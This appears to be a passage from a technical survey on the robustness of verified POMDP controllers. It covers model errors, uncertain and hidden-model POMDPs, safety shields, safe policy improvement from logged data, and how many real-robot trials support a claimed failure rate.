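An error in a single transition probability can be enough to make a verified controller unsafe. Consider again the robot at the crossing, which goes forward with probability $q$ at each step and must arrive safely with probability at least 0.85. If going forward succeeds with probability 0.9 and each waiting step carries a collision risk of $r$, the robot arrives safely with probability

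$$x = \frac{0.9\,q}{q + r\,(1-q)} .$$

The risk $r$ is 0.02 in the model, and a robot with $q = 0.3$ passes the check because it arrives with probability 0.860. If the true risk is 0.03, the same robot arrives with probability 0.841 and violates the requirement. Estimating a risk of 0.02 to within 0.005, with 95% confidence, requires records of about 3,000 waiting steps.

Requirements without a time limit are even more sensitive, because if the model leaves out a constant risk per step, however small, the true probability of staying safe forever is 0.

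### How much error a controller tolerates

Robots with $q = 0.3$ and $q = 0.5$ both pass at $r = 0.02$, but the first fails once $r$ exceeds 0.025 and the second once $r$ exceeds 0.059. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calculates such margins for errors in the sensor model. It looks for the largest $\delta$ such that every observation probability can be wrong by up to $\delta$ without the controller's value falling below a given limit.

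Suppose the agent in front of two doors must choose the safe one with probability at least 0.8, and in the model, listening identifies the safe door with probability 0.85. A controller that listens once meets this requirement as long as the true listening accuracy is at most 0.05 below the modeled value. A controller that listens three times and follows the majority tolerates an error of 0.137, because three sounds that are each correct with probability 0.713 produce a correct majority with probability 0.8.

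A larger $\delta$ can only lower the worst-case value, so a program can find the margin by binary search. Ten rounds narrow it down to within about 0.001. If the error may change with the history, the search takes polynomial time, since it is enough to consider errors that depend on the controller's memory node instead of the whole history. If the error must stay constant throughout a run, the search may take exponential time. A margin for changing errors also holds for constant ones, though it may be smaller than necessary.

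The method assumes that the transition probabilities are correct and that observations with probability 0 in the model never occur. Its guarantee also requires exact values, but the implementations that handle tens of thousands of states approximate them.

### The worst case over many models

Engineers who know roughly how large the errors are can include them in the model. An uncertain POMDP gives each probability as an interval, and a guarantee must hold for every choice of values in these intervals. Suppose the risk of waiting is between 0.01 and 0.03 and the probability of getting across is between 0.88 and 0.92. The robot with $q = 0.5$ then arrives safely with probability at least 0.854, so it meets the requirement in every case. For the robot with $q = 0.3$, the guaranteed probability is only 0.822.

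*Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020) defines uncertain POMDPs so that each transition is either possible under every choice of probabilities or impossible under all of them. This rules out an interval from 0 to 0.03, so engineers still have to know which transitions can happen. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) follows the common practice of choosing worst-case probabilities separately for each state and action.

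Separate choices can make the worst case far too pessimistic. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an obstacle in one of three places. Choosing the worst case separately for each place would put an obstacle in all three. The paper instead uses a hidden-model POMDP, which is a finite list of POMDPs that share their states, actions and observations. The real environment is one of the POMDPs on the list. A controller's robust value is its value in the worst model on the list.

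The agent in the example cannot see its own position, only whether there is an obstacle in its current row, and the wind sometimes blows it south. The three models differ in where the obstacle is. A controller optimised for one model hits the obstacle at least once, on average, in at least one of the other two. A two-node controller optimised for all three uses its memory to work out where the obstacle is, and hits it with a probability of at most about 2%.

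Their program RFPG found this controller by alternating between two steps. It first finds the model in which the current controller does worst, then adjusts the controller's probabilities by gradient ascent to improve the controller's value in that model. PAYNT finds the worst model without checking each one separately, because it merges transitions that many models share. The longest list in the experiments had about 131,000 models.

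The guarantee covers only the models on the list. In one test, Galesloot and colleagues optimised a controller for ten models from a family of 12,000 that differ in where the obstacles are. Its robust value was −149 on those ten models but −220 on the whole family. RFPG reached −206 when it used the whole family from the start.

### LEXPOP on lists of models

Hudák and colleagues extended LEXPOP, which trains a recurrent network and extracts a controller from it, to hidden-model POMDPs. After each extraction, PAYNT finds the model on which the controller performs worst and adds it to the collection used for the network's next round of training. The table compares the controllers LEXPOP extracted using the SIG network to those from RFPG. Each value is the average of ten one-hour runs, excluding the most extreme ones, and higher is better.

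| Task | Models on the list | States per model | RFPG | LEXPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299.24 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 12,000 | 380 | −205.05 | −218.29 |
| network | 140 | 4,000 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | −174.23 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228.42 | −170.53 |
| moving obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,113.79 | −86.86 |

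LEXPOP lost on the two tasks with the smallest models and won on the others. Its two largest wins, on the drone and the moving obstacles, came partly because Hudák and colleagues cut RFPG's controllers to a single memory node. RFPG computes its gradients over all states, and without this cut it could not finish even one round on these tasks. The comparison shows that RFPG does not scale to such models, but not how well its controllers would do with more memory.

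The drone controller succeeds with an average probability of at least 0.59 in all 3,200 models. This result depended on training on the worst models. When Hudák and colleagues chose models at random instead, training became unstable and the extracted controllers did much worse.

Cloning also lost more performance than with a single model, because the network's memory has to track both the hidden state and the model the agent is in. On avoid-large, the gap between the network and its controller grew as the network improved. A version of the cloning network with continuous memory closed the gap, so the loss came from the small number of memory nodes.

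### Shields need no probabilities

An engineer who knows what can happen, but not how likely it is, can still build a shield. A shield is a program that tracks the belief support and blocks every action that could lead out of the winning region. The agent can choose any of the remaining actions, so a shield can protect an unverified neural network.

In 2023, Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested shields on six grid tasks in which an agent must, for example, avoid moving robots or reach a goal before it runs out of fuel. They trained agents with five reinforcement learning algorithms, with and without a shield. Some agents also received the belief support as an additional input. The researchers then switched off the shield for some agents after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes, either suddenly or by applying it less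 and less often. These are the numbers of episodes with a safety violation for one of the algorithms, averaged over the six tasks:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield suddenly switched off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield gradually switched off | 27 | 5 |

Knowing the belief support helped unshielded agents learn but did not make them safe. Shields also often sped up learning. In one task, an unshielded agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it was rewarded much sooner.

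An agent that has learned with a shield does not keep the shield's guarantee once the shield is removed. Even when the shield was switched off gradually, a few violations remained. A shield also doesn't make the agent reach its goal quickly. In a task where the agent had to evade a pursuer, an agent moving at random reached the goal in 8% of episodes with a shield and in about 1% without one.

### What happens if a transition is missing

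Carr and colleagues prove that a shield remains valid even if every probability in the model is wrong, as long as the model has exactly the right transitions. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the model may also contain transitions that do not exist in reality, which make the shield more cautious than necessary but not unsafe. (One sentence in the paper states this condition backwards, but the formal definition is correct.) If the agent must also reach a goal, an extra transition can do harm, because the only route to the goal in the model may depend on it.

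A transition missing from the model can make the shield unsafe. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) describes a robot on a slippery floor that moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. It starts in cell 1 of a row, with an obstacle in cell 5. After one move east it may be in cell 2 or cell 3, so the shield blocks a second move east, which could take the robot from cell 3 into the obstacle.

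Now suppose the model leaves out the two-cell moves. The shield's belief support then contains only cell 2, and the shield allows the robot to go east again. The robot hits the obstacle if it slides both times, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it slides only once, the shield's estimate of the robot's position is wrong from then on, and its later decisions may be wrong too. Sometimes an observation will reveal the error because it is impossible in every state in the belief support. The updated support is then empty, and the robot can stop or call for help.

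Sheng and colleagues added shields to POMCP, which, like DESPOT, chooses its actions by sampling. The planner never entered an unsafe state with a shield, but without one it did so in every test model, between 0.5 and 192 times per run on average. They also split large models into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and computed a winning region for each. This made shields possible for a model with 1.2 million states, for which a single region took too long to compute.

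The planner approximates the belief with a sample of states, which may omit some possible states. In a sample of 10,000 states, a state with probability 1 in 10,000 is missing 37% of the time. If that state is the dangerous one, the shield may allow a fatal action even though the model is correct.

### Improving a strategy with recorded data

Sometimes there is no model, only a record of how an existing controller has behaved. A company might have years of maintenance logs from machines serviced on a fixed schedule, and want a better schedule for a new machine. In *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023) compute a new controller from such data, with a guarantee relative to the old controller (the baseline).

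The method treats each pair of memory node and observation as a fully visible state, and estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from the record. If an action occurs no more than $m$ times in one of these states, the new controller chooses it with the same probability as the baseline. For other actions, it may change the probabilities to improve on the baseline. The baseline needs to try different actions, since a record with only one action per state gives no information about alternatives.

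With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new controller's expected discounted reward is at most $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\ln\frac{2\,|N|\,|Z|\,|A|\,2^{|Z|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{estimated improvement}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the discount factor and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The formula needs a very large amount of data to give a useful bound. For four memory nodes, three observations, four actions, $\beta = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a maximum reward of 1, the first term falls to 0.05 only when $m$ is about 49 million. At $m = 100$, the largest value in the experiments, it would be 35, although no loss can exceed 1. The evidence that the method works at such small thresholds therefore comes only from the experiments.

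The theorem also assumes that every history longer than $k$ observations leads to the same rewards and the same future as some history of at most $k$ observations. A maze in the experiments nearly satisfies this for $k = 2$, and the method reliably improved on the baseline there. The two-door problem does not satisfy it for any $k$, because each additional sound changes the belief.

Simão and colleagues tested the method on 500 datasets per setting and found it more reliable than ordinary reinforcement learning from the same data. But when the baseline and the new controller could both remember only the current observation, the new controller sometimes did worse than the baseline, even with plenty of data. The baseline made random choices, which partly compensated for its lack of memory, while the new controller was deterministic. Giving the new controller more memory solved the problem.

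Here, "safe" means that the new controller is unlikely to earn much less reward than the baseline. If the baseline often crashes, the new controller may crash just as often, or even more often if other rewards make up for the crashes.

### How many trials support a claim

A test on the real system needs no model. If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the probability that it never fails is $(1-p)^n$. This is below 5% when $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. So after $n$ trials without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, gives exact limits of 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50.

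| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

In the model, the corridor controller succeeds with probability 0.999. Supporting the same claim with real runs would take 2,995 runs without a failure, or about 250 hours of testing at five minutes per run. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million runs for an error of 0.001, because halving the error quadruples the number of runs. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that RNN-ProVe, their sampling method for recurrent networks, also needs very large samples when violations are rare.

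The calculation assumes independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated if they share a set-up or an operator, or if the robot runs continuously. Suppose 50 successful trials came from five set-ups, and the set-up alone determined whether the robot succeeded. The test would then amount to five independent trials, and the upper limit would be 45% instead of 5.8%. In *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a study of robots with learned memory, the operator therefore resets and randomises the scene before every run.

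Tests of cloned strategies are usually much smaller than the table requires. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) examines four types of imitation-learning network on a low-cost robot arm, with ten real runs for most of the trained networks. It gives an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points for each, roughly one standard error. Five successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76%. The lighting was also dimmer than in the demonstrations, so the results partly measure how well the networks cope with that change.

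Better statistical methods can reduce the number of trials needed. *Physical AI* describes a test that compares two cloned strategies and stops as soon as the difference is clear, which takes up to 32% fewer trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real runs with many simulated ones to get a confidence interval for real performance. All these methods estimate performance under the test conditions, so ten-minute runs cannot establish that a robot is safe for ten hours or indefinitely.

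### Trials on real robots

*PriPG-RL* (Amiri, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) used a privileged planner to help train a strategy for a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. The robot had to cross an arena of about four by six metres with six cylindrical obstacles. The planner knew where the obstacles were, while the learned strategy received only the robot's position and the goal. The strategy learned from both the planner's actions and a reward.

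In simulation, the strategy reached the goal in all test runs. An earlier method that also used the planner succeeded in 35% and crashed in the rest. The evaluation used ten episodes and five training runs. If this amounts to 50 independent trials, the crash rate could still be as high as 5.8%. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout, so the strategy could have learned a fixed route around them without learning to detect them.

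In the laboratory trial, the real robot avoided all obstacles and reached the goal, which shows that a strategy learned in simulation can control a real robot. The trial does not show how often the strategy would fail, because Amiri and colleagues do not report how many runs they made, and a single successful run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Ten motion-capture cameras measured the robot's position to within a fraction of a millimetre, so the trial also did not test how the strategy performs with poor position data.

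Reports of a formally verified POMDP controller in regular use are hard to find, and Sheng and colleagues leave real robots to future work. Perhaps the closest case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Kraske and colleagues cite it as an example of a strategy that needs validation under many sensor models before deployment. Its designers used an approximation called QMDP, which chooses actions as if the state would become fully visible after the next step. QMDP therefore assigns no value to gathering information, and the value it computes for a strategy is not guaranteed to hold in the partially observable model.
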